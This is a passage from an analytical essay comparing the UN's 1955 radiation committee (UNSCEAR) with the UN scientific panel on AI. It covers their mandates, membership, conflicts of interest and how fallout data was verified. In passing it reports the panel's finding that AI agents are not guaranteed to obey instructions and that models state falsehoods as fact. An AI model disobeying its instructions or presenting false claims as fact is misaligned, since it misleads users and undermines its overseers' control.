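The limits turned out to be looser than they looked. A body that must judge reports and summarise them can hardly avoid comparing them, and the committee's 1958 report contained estimates and conclusions that the members had worked out together, much as India had wanted. (The members also fought over whether it should call for an end to tests.)

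More important, the resolution let the committee study fallout from nuclear weapons, though not the weapons themselves. The committee could not discuss whether a state needed another test, but it could measure the strontium-90 in children's bones after one. It could therefore examine the most sensitive military activity of the decade, as long as it kept to the effects on people. Britain's insistence on treating all radiation alike actually helped, because nobody could then exclude a dose on the grounds that a weapon had produced it.

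### The AI Panel's civilian limit

Seventy years later, Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the AI Panel's terms of reference. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a UN University researcher who had worked for the advisory body that proposed the panel, calls the negotiations arduous in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published in The Global Observatory.

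The resulting mandate is broad on civilian uses of AI. UNSCEAR deals with one physical hazard, while the AI Panel may assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general. Its first report covers subjects from crop prediction and labour markets to child safety and elections. Some of these divide rival states as sharply as weapons do. For instance, the report warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture", a politically charged phrase for a body appointed with the votes of Russia and China.

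The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes resolution 79/325, under which its activities "are limited to the non-military domain". It therefore leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons. It also leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that this concerns the military domain.

The panel is also limited by doing no experiments. The United Nations describes its task as synthesizing and analysing existing research. Fournier-Tombs sees this as an advantage because scientists anywhere can contribute by publishing. It also means governments don't have to worry about UN inspectors testing their companies' models. But the United Nations also calls the panel an early-warning system, and published research is a slow source of warnings. The panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems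 can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if a study is published a year after its experiments, the leading systems by then can complete tasks about three to eight times as long as the systems it tested could. By contrast, a year-old measurement of strontium-90 in soil is still nearly right because strontium-90 decays slowly.

### Where civilian use ends

The civilian limit is easy to apply to a guided missile or a reading tutor, but harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the same system can serve both a hospital and an army.

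A company can use an AI model that finds flaws in code and writes software to exploit them to repair its products. A criminal can use the same model to extort money from a hospital, and a military unit can use it to prepare an attack on a rival's power grid. The panel may study the first two uses, and it reports that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks. Its references include Anthropic's technical report on the model Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. All three uses require the same skill, so a defence ministry can learn much of what it wants to know from a finding about how well models detect flaws. The panel cannot ask which states are collecting flaws for later use, or how an attack might escalate.

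For biological weapons, the panel's scope depends on who is using the AI. The panel lists malicious use by non-state actors among its evidence gaps and notes studies in which AI lowers the expertise needed to develop and deploy dangerous agents. A state laboratory that asked the same model the same questions would fall outside the mandate. Readers cannot simply apply the studies' finding to state laboratories, because specialists gain less from basic instruction than novices do and may gain more from help with advanced problems.

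Command systems are the hardest case for a civilian panel. Suppose an army connects a general-purpose model to its radar and satellite reports and asks it to summarise the situation and suggest responses. The panel's report finds that language models can present false statements as fact, that users often mistake fluency for reliability, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. Military commanders can read these findings, but the panel also insists that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and not just the model. Tests in offices and clinics cannot show how officers would use the model with ten minutes to decide whether an attack had begun. To meet its own standard, the panel would have to study military use, which its mandate excludes.

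Computing power does not come in separate civilian and military forms. The panel reports the American and Chinese shares of the largest known computing clusters mainly as evidence of unequal access, but a military planner can read the same figures as an estimate of strength. The panel is allowed to count chips but not to ask how many the armed forces use or could take over in a crisis. A government that wanted an accurate count removed could argue that any inventory of strategic resources is a military matter, and the wording of the resolution would not clearly contradict this.

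In these cases the panel can usually describe what AI systems are able to do, but it can't cover what armed forces do with them. UNSCEAR's mandate was almost the opposite, covering the consequences of a military activity but not the capabilities of the weapons. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a radiation dose, whoever caused it, while AI has no comparable unit of harm. The resolution could still have come closer to the bargain of 1955 by letting the panel study what military AI does to civilians while keeping it away from weapon designs and war plans.

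The panel's plans stay within its non-military mandate. The panel mentions possible briefs on the environment, child safety, governance instruments, space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. Fournier-Tombs had thought it might begin with global risks that overlap with existing UN work, including peace and security. Space and quantum technology have obvious military uses, so the question of what the panel may study will come up again. The panel also says it is ready to take on new tasks set by member states, although a military task would presumably require the Assembly to change its resolution.

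### Informing policy without prescribing it

The panel describes its findings as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Under such a rule, a panel may state what a policy would do but may not recommend it. A radiation committee could estimate how many cancers another year of tests at the present rate would cause, but it could not say that the tests should stop. A government that wanted the weapons enough might accept the estimate and continue testing.

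The panel's first report comes close to recommending policy in several places. It describes "a balanced approach to AI governance" as one that combines binding law with softer instruments such as voluntary commitments and technical standards. It also finds that existing meetings between governments, developers and scientists are partial and ad hoc, that "more sustained processes are needed", and that a platform based at the United Nations is one promising option. Many readers will agree with these mild statements, but a government that opposes binding AI laws has some reason to call the first a recommendation, and one that distrusts the UN will notice that a UN panel is calling a UN platform promising. The panel could have avoided both complaints by setting out what each arrangement had achieved so far, without calling any approach "balanced".

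The panel could strictly obey the rule against prescribing policy and still produce findings that governments dislike. Fournier-Tombs asks how anyone will know whether AI policies work unless the panel assesses risk in a way that allows comparison from year to year. The panel admits that there is little evidence on how well governance instruments work, and it plans to examine the question. A finding that a country's flagship law had made no difference would prescribe nothing, but it would still embarrass the government that passed the law. The rule should allow such findings, because a panel that had to withhold unwelcome facts as well as advice would publish little worth reading.

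### Does a narrow mandate keep rivals at the table?

The case for a narrow mandate is strongest for the committee's founding in 1955. Britain had announced that it would vote against every amendment on weapons, and the United States wanted the subject handled elsewhere. If the resolution had called for an end to tests, one or both might have stayed away, and the committee would have lost at least one of the three states that knew most about fallout. The Soviet Union joined even though it didn't get what it wanted. So the states with the most to lose from a wide mandate probably set the limits, and the others accepted membership on those terms.

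Narrow terms also make it easier to sign an awkward finding, because signing doesn't commit the government to changing its policy. Each signature is then slightly weaker evidence, but narrower terms can still be worthwhile. Suppose that under a narrower mandate the reluctant state in the earlier example signs 80 of 100 true warnings instead of 60, and 20 of 100 false ones instead of 10. A signature now raises readers' belief that a warning is true to 80 percent instead of 86, but they get a signature on 20 more of every 100 true warnings. A refusal also becomes more informative, since it lowers their belief to 20 percent instead of 31.

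The AI Panel's record is less encouraging. The Assembly created the panel by consensus, which would very likely have been impossible if its mandate had covered military AI. Limiting it to civilian AI may have been necessary for the United States to consent to its creation, but that did not secure American support. Within six months, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

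Critics of the limit can also point out that it excludes the questions on which rivals most need shared facts. Two governments that disagree about AI tutoring can each set their own policy. But if each believes that the other is about to automate its command systems or launch an attack on its power grid, both may rush to do the same, and either may be wrong about the other. Fournier-Tombs calls technical consensus a prerequisite for any global commitment to protect people from AI harms. If she is right, negotiators on military AI will need a source of consensus other than the panel.

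Secrecy weakens this objection. A panel that only synthesises existing research would find little on the command systems that the United States or China actually uses, and a resolution cannot force an army to publish. A mandate to cover military AI might have produced a thin chapter and much suspicion. In 1955 governments could not keep the evidence secret, because fallout crossed borders and outside physicists could analyse it, but an AI model in a command post leaves no such trace.

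But plenty of relevant evidence is public. Researchers can study how people under time pressure respond to confident machine advice, or how often models misread ambiguous reports, without seeing classified documents. The panel may examine this work in hospitals and financial markets. The harmful part of its mandate is the ban on explaining what the same results imply for a missile warning centre.

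## Government delegates or independent experts

After agreeing on what a panel may study, governments have to decide who sits on it. UNSCEAR's members are states, while the AI Panel's are individuals. In the negotiations over both bodies, countries that lacked the technology wanted more say over membership, and richer countries resisted.

### From eleven seats to fifteen

The draft resolution of 1955 gave seats on the committee to only eleven states, including the three that were testing nuclear weapons. According to the UN General Assembly's record, Krishna Menon of India thought it essential to avoid "creating an oligarchy in the field of atomic energy". He believed that countries with no commitments in the field might be the best qualified to examine the facts, though he did not want to suggest that Soviet or American scientists would be biased. He proposed adding Egypt and Mexico.

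Sir Pierson Dixon of Britain replied that the committee needed the most experienced scientists and that geography should not be the main consideration. He thought eleven members, with alternates and advisers, would work most efficiently. Argentina had complained that none of the eleven states was Spanish-speaking. Dixon suggested an informal remedy, like the Danish idea that Sweden's member might call on other Scandinavian scientists. The American delegate also opposed any enlargement, saying a bigger committee would be unwieldy.

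Both sides had a point. Many of the people who knew most about fallout worked for the governments that had produced it. Scientists from uncommitted states had less reason to slant the results, but they were often less able to notice when someone else did.

The twenty Latin American states had enough votes to decide the matter. Ecuador, speaking for all of them, pointed out that the draft gave four seats to "Anglo-Saxon" countries and one to Latin America. It asked for Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt to be added. Brazil supported the amendment although it already had a seat. Including a European and an Arab state probably won votes outside the region, though Belgium was not a neutral choice, since its colony in the Congo had supplied much of the uranium for the first American bombs. The amendment passed, increasing the committee from eleven members to fifteen.

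The Soviet Union failed to get seats for the People's Republic of China and Romania. The government on Taiwan then held China's UN seat, and the dispute over who represented China kept out Beijing's scientists and its data. Romania was not yet a UN member and joined eleven days after the resolution passed. The sponsors did include Japan, which was also outside the UN but belonged to several of its specialized agencies.

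China's exclusion mattered more over time. China carried out more than twenty atmospheric nuclear tests between 1964 and 1980 but did not join UNSCEAR until 1986. Before then, the committee had to assess the fallout from those tests without a Chinese scientist taking part.

### How a state fills its seat

The 1955 resolution asked each government to designate one scientist as its representative. Menon had wanted the text to say "scientists", because one person could not do the work alone and would end up choosing his own colleagues, which Menon thought governments should do. Dixon feared that having more than one scientist per government would make the committee too large, and preferred a Canadian suggestion to let each scientist call on alternates and consultants. Governments now usually send a small delegation and don't need the UN's approval for its members.

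The best reason for appointing countries instead of individuals came from Brazil's delegate, who said the committee could then draw on all of each country's resources, whereas even an outstanding individual could contribute only his own work. This was an advantage in studying fallout, because a national delegation could bring measurements from a network of laboratories.

The General Assembly has enlarged the committee four times:

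| Year | Members | States added |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 20 | West Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan |
| 1986 | 21 | China |
| 2011 | 27 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine |
| 2021 | 31 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

The 2011 enlargement took the longest to settle. By 2007, six states had told the UN that they wanted to join. They attended as observers while the Assembly argued about the cost of a bigger committee and what should qualify a state for a seat. The Assembly asked the committee to develop objective criteria for both present and future members. This could have been awkward for older members, because a founding state that sent few specialists might fail a test that an applicant passed. The Assembly eventually admitted all six applicants, and no existing member lost its seat.

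### A shared interest in nuclear power

A larger committee is not necessarily more varied. In 2014, nineteen national affiliates of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors that had won the Nobel Peace Prize, published a critique of UNSCEAR's report on Fukushima. Announcing the critique, Alex Rosen of the German affiliate wrote that the committee's delegates came "from nuclear states with vested interests" and had a biased view of nuclear energy.

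The charge is largely right about the states. Of the 31 members, 22 generate nuclear power, compared with about one in six UN members. Seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states have seats. Some of the nine members without power reactors also have a stake, since Egypt is building reactors, Poland plans to, and Australia exports uranium.

Another weakness of Menon's plan to rely on uncommitted states was that states do not stay uncommitted. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and now runs more than twenty power reactors, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Seats on UNSCEAR have no time limit, so a state keeps its seat even if its interests change.

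The institutions that delegates come from are harder to judge. The first American representative, the pathologist Shields Warren, had directed the division of biology and medicine at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the weapons programme. The committee's more recent chairs include Wolfgang Weiss of Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection, Carl-Magnus Larsson of Australia's radiation regulator, Yoshiharu Yonekura of Japan's National Institute of Radiological Sciences, and Hans Vanmarcke of the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre.

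None of these five worked for a company that sells nuclear electricity. But the Belgian centre runs research reactors and develops new ones, and a regulator has some interest in finding that its existing limits are safe enough. Five people are also a small sample, and chairs may not be typical of delegates. The evidence supports a weaker charge than Rosen's, that delegates tend to come from official institutions that treat managing nuclear technology as normal.

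In the committee's defence, people who measure radiation professionally mostly work for such institutions, and a panel without them would know much less. The members' interests also differ more than the word "nuclear" suggests. Weiss chaired the committee when it began its work on Fukushima in 2011, the same year Germany decided to give up nuclear power. A German government had little to gain from playing down a reactor accident. These points weaken the accusation of a common plan, but they do not fully answer the worry that people with similar training and employers may share assumptions that none of them questions.

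### How the AI Panel got its forty members

At the start of the negotiations on the AI Panel, the Group of 77 (G77), the bloc of developing countries that Oweke had represented, wanted governments to have a large role. In February, the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) proposed a structure like the IPCC's, in which government representatives would form a plenary and elect the panel's leaders, and independent scientists would do the research in working groups. In March, the G77 also rejected a selection committee, since states would elect the leaders themselves.

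Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, tried several compromises. Under their first draft, twenty experts appointed by the Secretary-General would have controlled the panel's work, and the General Assembly would have elected forty advisers. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, summarises the draft in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

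CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a second version, in which an appointment committee of twenty would have chosen the panel's forty members. States would have nominated and elected half of that committee, and the Secretary-General would have picked the rest. States would also have met twice a year in a plenary on AI to discuss the panel's work.

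By June, the next draft had dropped both the committee and the plenary. That draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), let the Secretary-General recommend forty people for the General Assembly to appoint. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, reported that month that the G77 and China could not support the current text and insisted on the primacy of member states.

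The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept the Secretary-General's list but made small concessions. Under the June draft, he was to consider nominations from member states "and other nominations". The final text mentions only nominations from member states and adds that he should take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. When the Assembly adopted it, the G77 joined the consensus but repeated its call for meaningful participation in nominations.

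The rules on conflicts of interest also changed. The June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A UN draft with the same title, from later that month, made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives. It also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of any nationality. The final resolution applied the same limit to affiliations as well.

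Candidates could apply from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, the post was unpaid and lasted three years, and applicants had to submit a form and a CV of at most three pages, in English. Unpaid work is easier to accept for people whose employers will give them the time, which favours large companies and well-funded universities. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies had reviewed the candidates.

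The resulting list was broad enough that the G77 group of developing countries supported it in February 2026 and recognised the effort to spread the seats geographically. But a count by nationality can mislead. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, counted where members live and found nine in the United States, though only two are American nationals. Africa has eight members by nationality but three by residence. Kherroubi Garcia points out that people who move abroad keep their background, and that the panel gains from their experience of more than one country. Residence may still matter more than nationality when judging the pressure on members, because it often determines who employs a scientist and funds the work.

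### The Russian nominee and the company researchers

The General Assembly voted on all forty names together, so a state could not vote against one person alone. Ukraine's delegate, whose country was then at war with Russia, supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. He said that this person had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026).

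The only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page describes him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. The state owns a majority of Sberbank, which develops its own AI models, so Neznamov has ties to both a government and an AI developer.

But if ties to a government disqualified people, the panel would lose members from several other countries. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor in Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, the Australian government's science agency. Many people would trust them more than a manager at Sberbank because they trust Japan and Australia more, but the resolution has no rule that distinguishes these cases. It requires candidates to disclose their interests but lists none that would disqualify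 a candidate.

The four members who work for large American technology companies come from other countries:

| Member | Nationality | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce (also a professor at Stanford) |

The panel therefore has more employees of American technology companies than American citizens. These members do not count as American under the limit on nationality, and the limit on affiliation does not apply because each has a different employer. Neither rule stops an industry from filling many seats if those seats are spread across different companies.

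The European Union chose a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. The EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires that members not be employees or contractors of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Under that rule, all four would have had to choose between their jobs and the panel. The EU's panel needs the rule more than a panel that only reviews research, because it helps enforce a law against these companies. But a review panel's finding on whether safeguards work can also be worth a great deal to a company.

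Disclosure is meant to deal with such cases, but only the people who receive the declarations can use them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the objection does not come from an opponent of the idea. They compare three existing practices. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommend that the AI Panel adopt the agency's approach and add a committee that can make members stand aside from certain subjects. The resolution did not create such a committee, although Ahmed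 reported in September that the UN has since acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

### Who can punish a member for a finding

The AI Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so nobody is allowed to instruct them. Someone with a stake in a finding may still be able to punish a member for supporting it, and a useful test of independence is whether anyone could.

Both American members, Vipin Kumar at Minnesota and Martha Palmer at Colorado, are professors at state universities. The federal government does not employ them and cannot recall them as it could a delegate to UNSCEAR. Senior American professors usually have tenure, which makes it very hard to dismiss them for their opinions. But federal agencies pay for much of the computer science research at American universities, so a professor who angered the government might have more trouble getting the next grant.

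Public employees differ in how directly they depend on officials. Jian Wang, who designed Alibaba's cloud computing system, directs Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government founded with a university and Alibaba. The director of such an institute depends on officials far more directly than a tenured professor does. The UN's page lists no employer for China's other member, Haitao Song, so readers cannot apply the test there.

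A company researcher has a clearer problem, because an employer can usually dismiss a researcher or withhold a promotion. The researcher may also own shares whose value depends on what the panel says. Oweke notes that some companies with employees on the panel have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. But company researchers know things about training and testing that professors do not. Even when confidentiality agreements bar them from giving details, they can tell colleagues that a published claim is naive.

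Four people out of forty cannot control a broad consensus, but they could have much more influence in a small group. If eight members drafted a chapter on the safety of frontier models and two of them worked for companies that build such models, company employees would make up a quarter of the group instead of a tenth. It would make sense for those two to explain how testing works and for the other six to draw the conclusions. In a chapter on crop prediction or court records, the same two people might have no significant conflict of interest.

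The hardest case is an expert whose government can punish dissent. A Manila court convicted Maria Ressa, one of the panel's co-chairs, of cyber libel in 2020, after her news site, Rappler, had spent years reporting critically on the Philippine government. She kept publishing, but few scientists have her fame to protect them. If the panel concluded that AI censorship was harming people, a Chinese or Russian member who publicly agreed would run a risk that a Chilean member would not. Living abroad reduces the risk, but a government can still put pressure on a member through relatives at home or an expiring passport.

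Disclosure forms cannot solve the problem of pressure at home, because a member under such pressure may have no hidden interest to declare. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not require members to endorse every point, which gives them some protection, because a member under pressure can say that he disagreed with the offending sentence. But the rule also deprives readers of that member's endorsement, which would be unusually persuasive.

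### What each arrangement protects against

Governments find it harder to disown the work of a committee on which they sit. If an American delegate to UNSCEAR helps to write an estimate and raises no objection, the US government cannot easily dismiss it later as the work of foreigners. The two Americans on the AI Panel do not commit their government to anything. State membership also makes one kind of interest easy to see, because everyone knows which government a delegate answers to. A reader has to look up forty biographies to learn as much about the AI Panel's members, and may still miss interests such as a consulting contract.

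Delegates are more exposed to pressure from their own governments, though. A government that dislikes its scientist's judgement can send someone else the following year without giving a reason. A scientist who expects this may keep quiet, and outsiders will see only that the delegation agreed. The terms of the AI Panel's members run until February 2029, and the resolution contains no procedure for removing a member early. This protects members who annoy a government, but also those who fail to declare an interest.

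State membership also does not correct for interests that the states share. Adding more states to UNSCEAR did not solve this problem, because most of the new members also used nuclear power. Choosing individuals should make it easier to include people from outside the dominant institutions, and the AI Panel has a journalist, a philosopher and a specialist in children's rights. But its members can still share an outlook. Kherroubi Garcia found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering among them, and many probably owe their careers to the growth of AI. They could assume that AI will go ahead in any case, even if most of them do not work for technology companies.

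Rival states are unlikely to trust one another's employees, so independent experts look like the better choice for drafting a report on AI, provided the panel publishes their interests and keeps them away from chapters in which they have a stake. Governments can still advise on a report without drafting it, as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) shows. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, took advice on its content from a panel of representatives nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The representatives were also to promote the findings at home. Several were senior science advisers, such as Canada's Mona Nemer, who could take an unwelcome finding directly to their ministers. The AI Panel has no such group, so a government that doubts one of its findings may have nobody at home who saw how the panel reached it.

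## Who holds the data, and who can check it

Brazil's delegate argued in 1955 that a committee of states could draw on the laboratories of whole countries. He was right, but the United States, which had the most fallout laboratories, was also testing bombs. UNSCEAR had no instruments of its own, so its early information about fallout came largely from the American government. The AI Panel similarly depends on companies for information, and has fewer ways to check what they say.

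### Access and checking

A panel can have access to the measurements and records it needs without being able to check them independently, meaning without relying on whoever supplied them. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a government hands over every reading from its milk survey but doesn't let foreigners test the milk. The panel can redo the arithmetic, but it can't tell whether an official altered the readings beforehand. Joseph Rotblat had the opposite problem after the Bravo test, when he had measurements of the debris but no access to American records.

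A state's reluctant agreement to a finding adds little credibility if the state signs only because its scientists cannot test the finding. Reassuring figures need checking even more, because a low estimate from the government that caused the fallout is believable mainly when a rival has tried to refute it and failed.

### Measuring fallout in the 1950s

The cheapest way to collect fallout was with a square of sticky film about 30 centimetres across. An observer fixed it to a stand about a metre above the ground, left it there for a day and posted it to a laboratory, which was in New York for the American network. Technicians burned the film and counted the beta particles (fast electrons) coming from the ash.

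The count showed how much radioactivity had landed but not which substances produced it. To estimate the strontium-90, the laboratory had to assume when the bomb had exploded, because the mixture changes as the short-lived fragments decay. In a season with several tests, that assumption could be badly wrong. Heavy rain also washed some of the dust off the film.

Other stations pumped a known volume of air through a filter and measured the radioactivity of what it caught. Natural radon also leaves radioactive dust on the filter, but nearly all of it decays within a few days, so technicians waited before measuring. The US Air Force flew filters above 70,000 feet and collected 3,700 samples between 1957 and 1960. Meteorologists used the samples to estimate how long fallout stays in the stratosphere, and so how much fallout from past tests had yet to come down.

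Soil accumulates fallout over years, so it is a good record of the total. Measuring strontium-90 in it is slow because the isotope emits only beta particles, which are hard to tell apart from those of other substances. Chemists therefore dissolved the strontium out of the soil with acid, purified it and waited about two weeks for some of it to decay into yttrium-90, which they separated and counted. Yttrium-90 loses half its activity every 64 hours, so if the count fell at that rate, they knew they had the right substance and could calculate how much strontium had produced it.

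For food and bone, scientists compared the strontium-90 with the calcium in the same sample. Cows and people absorb calcium more readily than strontium. The ratio of strontium-90 to calcium in milk is roughly a tenth of that in the cow's feed, and the ratio in new bone is roughly a quarter of that in the diet. If grass has a ratio of 200, in the units of the time, the milk should have about 20. A child who gets nearly all her calcium from that milk should have about 5 in her new bone.

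These relationships made lying harder. A government that falsely reported clean milk would also have had to produce matching figures for soil, grass and bone, usually from different laboratories. Bone was the hardest to obtain because it came from dead bodies, preferably children's. American collectors seldom told the families why they wanted it.

### A network built to watch foreign bombs

The measuring stations existed because of espionage, as the historian Nestor Herran recounts in a chapter of *Living in a Nuclear World* (edited by Bensaude-Vincent, Boudia and Sato). In 1943 the head of the American bomb project asked the physicist Luis Alvarez for a way to detect German reactors from the air. Alvarez chose to look for xenon-133, a gas that reactors release, and flights in autumn 1944 confirmed that Germany had no advanced nuclear programme. In 1948 the US military compared several ways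 of detecting explosions during its own tests in the Marshall Islands and found airborne radioactivity the most promising at long range. A year later, American and British stations and aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb.

During the 1950s, the United States combined several signals from each foreign nuclear test. The electromagnetic pulse gave the time of the explosion, sound waves gave its force, seismic waves gave its location, and debris showed what the bomb was made of.

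Research on health grew out of the same military work. In 1951, Gabriel, a secret study of how many bombs a country could use before fallout became a serious health problem, identified strontium-90 as a particular danger. Project Sunshine, under Willard Libby, then tested human bone, milk, soil, water and air from America and other countries for fallout. The US government did not declassify the project's data until 1956, so the largest survey of fallout in the world was still secret when the General Assembly created UNSCEAR in December 1955.

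UNSCEAR's 1958 report included the first global map of strontium-90 from fallout. It drew on 350 stations, most of them American. The largest single block was a network of 122 that the US Weather Bureau had coordinated since 1955:

| Who ran the stations | Number |
|---|---|
| US Weather Bureau, in the continental United States | 39 |
| US Weather Bureau, overseas | 14 |
| US Air Weather Service, overseas | 23 |
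| US State Department | 31 |
| US Navy and Coast Guard | 3 |
| Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, the American-funded survivor study in Japan | 2 |
| Canadian weather and atomic energy agencies | 10 |

Without these stations, the committee could hardly have drawn a world map. The readings' military origin does not make them false, because an intelligence service wants accurate measurements of foreign bombs to avoid misleading its own government. The greater risk was that the government would release the data selectively. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission said it had given UNSCEAR all its fallout data. That may have been true of data on strontium in soil and milk, but it surely was not true of the detailed analyses of fresh debris, which could reveal how a bomb worked and how much the Americans knew about Soviet bombs.

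Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, describes diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques that governments used to control the committee's scientific debate and its public image. He also finds that by working together, scientists from rival states formed a network that aspired to objectivity and independence. Outsiders could best tell whether government control or the scientists' independence prevailed by comparing the committee's numbers with measurements that Washington did not control.

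### How other states could check

Fallout made such a comparison possible because it crossed borders. Debris from the stratosphere comes down mainly with rain, so places at similar latitudes with similar rainfall receive similar amounts. Suppose a testing state reports 10 units of strontium-90 per square kilometre of its farmland, but three countries at the same latitude, with about as much rain, find 19, 20 and 22 units in their own soil. All three have good reason to doubt the state's figure, even though they haven't seen its records or entered its territory. A state that expects this comparison has little to gain from underreporting.

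By the late 1950s many countries could measure radiation. France had 15 monitoring stations at home and at least one in Tahiti, Sweden had 18 and Italy had 17. A 1959 survey for a European nuclear agency counted 144 stations in fifteen countries. Not all of them were independent of the Americans. Some Norwegian stations belonged to the US military network, and Britain contributed data to that network from 19 of its own stations.

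Citizens could also take measurements. The Consumers Union, an American consumer group, measured strontium-90 in milk across the United States, and a citizens' committee in St. Louis surveyed it in children's teeth. Both acted because they distrusted their own government, which shows that people inside a country, as well as those outside it, want independent checks.

A sample is of limited use to someone who can't interpret it. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale (now Sellafield) in England. The French network detected the release and identified its cause. Ireland's weather service, much closer to the fire, also recorded a rise in radioactivity but attributed it to bomb tests.

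The check also worked only for fallout that reached other countries. Scientists in Stockholm could not test Ralph Lapp's figure for the dose 110 miles downwind of the Bravo explosion, because most of the local fallout never left the Pacific. Air sampling cannot measure illness in another country either.

### The explosion in the Urals

On 29 September 1957, a few days before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. Most of the debris fell on the site, and the rest settled along a strip a few hundred kilometres long, all of it inside the Soviet Union. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years but did not announce the accident. The Soviet Union had a seat on UNSCEAR, which was then preparing its 1958 report.

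Western Europe learned of the accident in 1976, when the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a magazine article. Some Western nuclear officials did not believe him. Others found support for his account in Soviet scientific journals, according to Herran's chapter in Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues. Soviet ecologists had published studies of plants, fish and other animals living with strontium-90 without explaining how it had got there, and the contaminated areas were much too large for a deliberate experiment.

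Membership of the committee did not make the Soviet government disclose an accident that its rivals could not prove. Rivals may also keep quiet about what they know. CIA documents released in 1977 showed that the agency had received reports of an accident at the plant years before Medvedev wrote about it. The agency may have kept quiet to protect its sources, and the American government did not want the public to worry about its own plutonium plants.

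Hiding such an accident later became harder. By the early 1980s new germanium detectors could pick up about a millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one atomic decay per second). In late 2017 stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, and their measurements narrowed the source down to a region. Russia's weather service connected the ruthenium with the Mayak plant, but the state company that runs the plant denied a release.

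### Soviet medical records after Chernobyl

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, a monitor at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant gave one of the first warnings in the West, within about two days. The Soviet government soon admitted the accident. Dozens of countries measured the fallout on their own soil, so UNSCEAR did not need to trust Soviet figures for the doses in Sweden or Germany. Later that year, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify others of accidents whose radiation may cross a border.

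But the people with the highest doses lived in the Soviet Union, and Soviet authorities held their medical records. The historian Kate Brown, in *Classified! The secret radiation files*, alleges that secrecy and the assumptions of Western experts hid much of the damage. In the summer after the accident, Soviet doctors examined 70,000 children and more than 100,000 adults in Ukraine alone. For several years they filed their results in classified documents, while Soviet spokesmen told foreigners that residents' health had not changed. Restrictions on health data lasted until June 1989.

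In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency organised an outside assessment with about 200 volunteer scientists, who compared 800 people from contaminated places with 800 living nearby. Brown writes that the KGB refused to share doctors' measurements of radioactivity in patients' bodies, and that someone stole four computers containing such data during the summer of the first visits. The scientists instead estimated doses from radiation levels in the surroundings and what people remembered eating.

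Brown's most serious charge concerns thyroid cancer in children. Soviet doctors gave the visitors tissue samples from cases that were occurring at 20 to 30 times the usual rate. Fred Mettler, the American who led the health group, took the samples to his laboratory in New Mexico and told a meeting in 1991 that they had "checked out". The project's report nevertheless called the accounts of such cancers "anecdotal in nature", though it said more cases might appear later. Brown adds that a 1996 UNSCEAR review, which Mettler and two others edited, dismissed about half the studies it had gathered, mostly Soviet ones, as poor or unverified.

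Critics have disputed Brown's account on several points. Jim Smith, a British environmental scientist who has worked around Chernobyl for decades, wrote a harsh review of her 2019 book on the disaster, arguing that she had neglected much of the published research on doses and health. Some of the recorded illness may also reflect screening, since doctors who examine a hundred thousand people find illnesses that would otherwise go unrecorded. Evgenii Konoplia, the Belarusian scientist on whose 1989 report Brown relies, raised this possibility himself, though he pointed out that the rates had risen in each of three years. Health was also getting worse in parts of the collapsing Soviet Union that had received little fallout.

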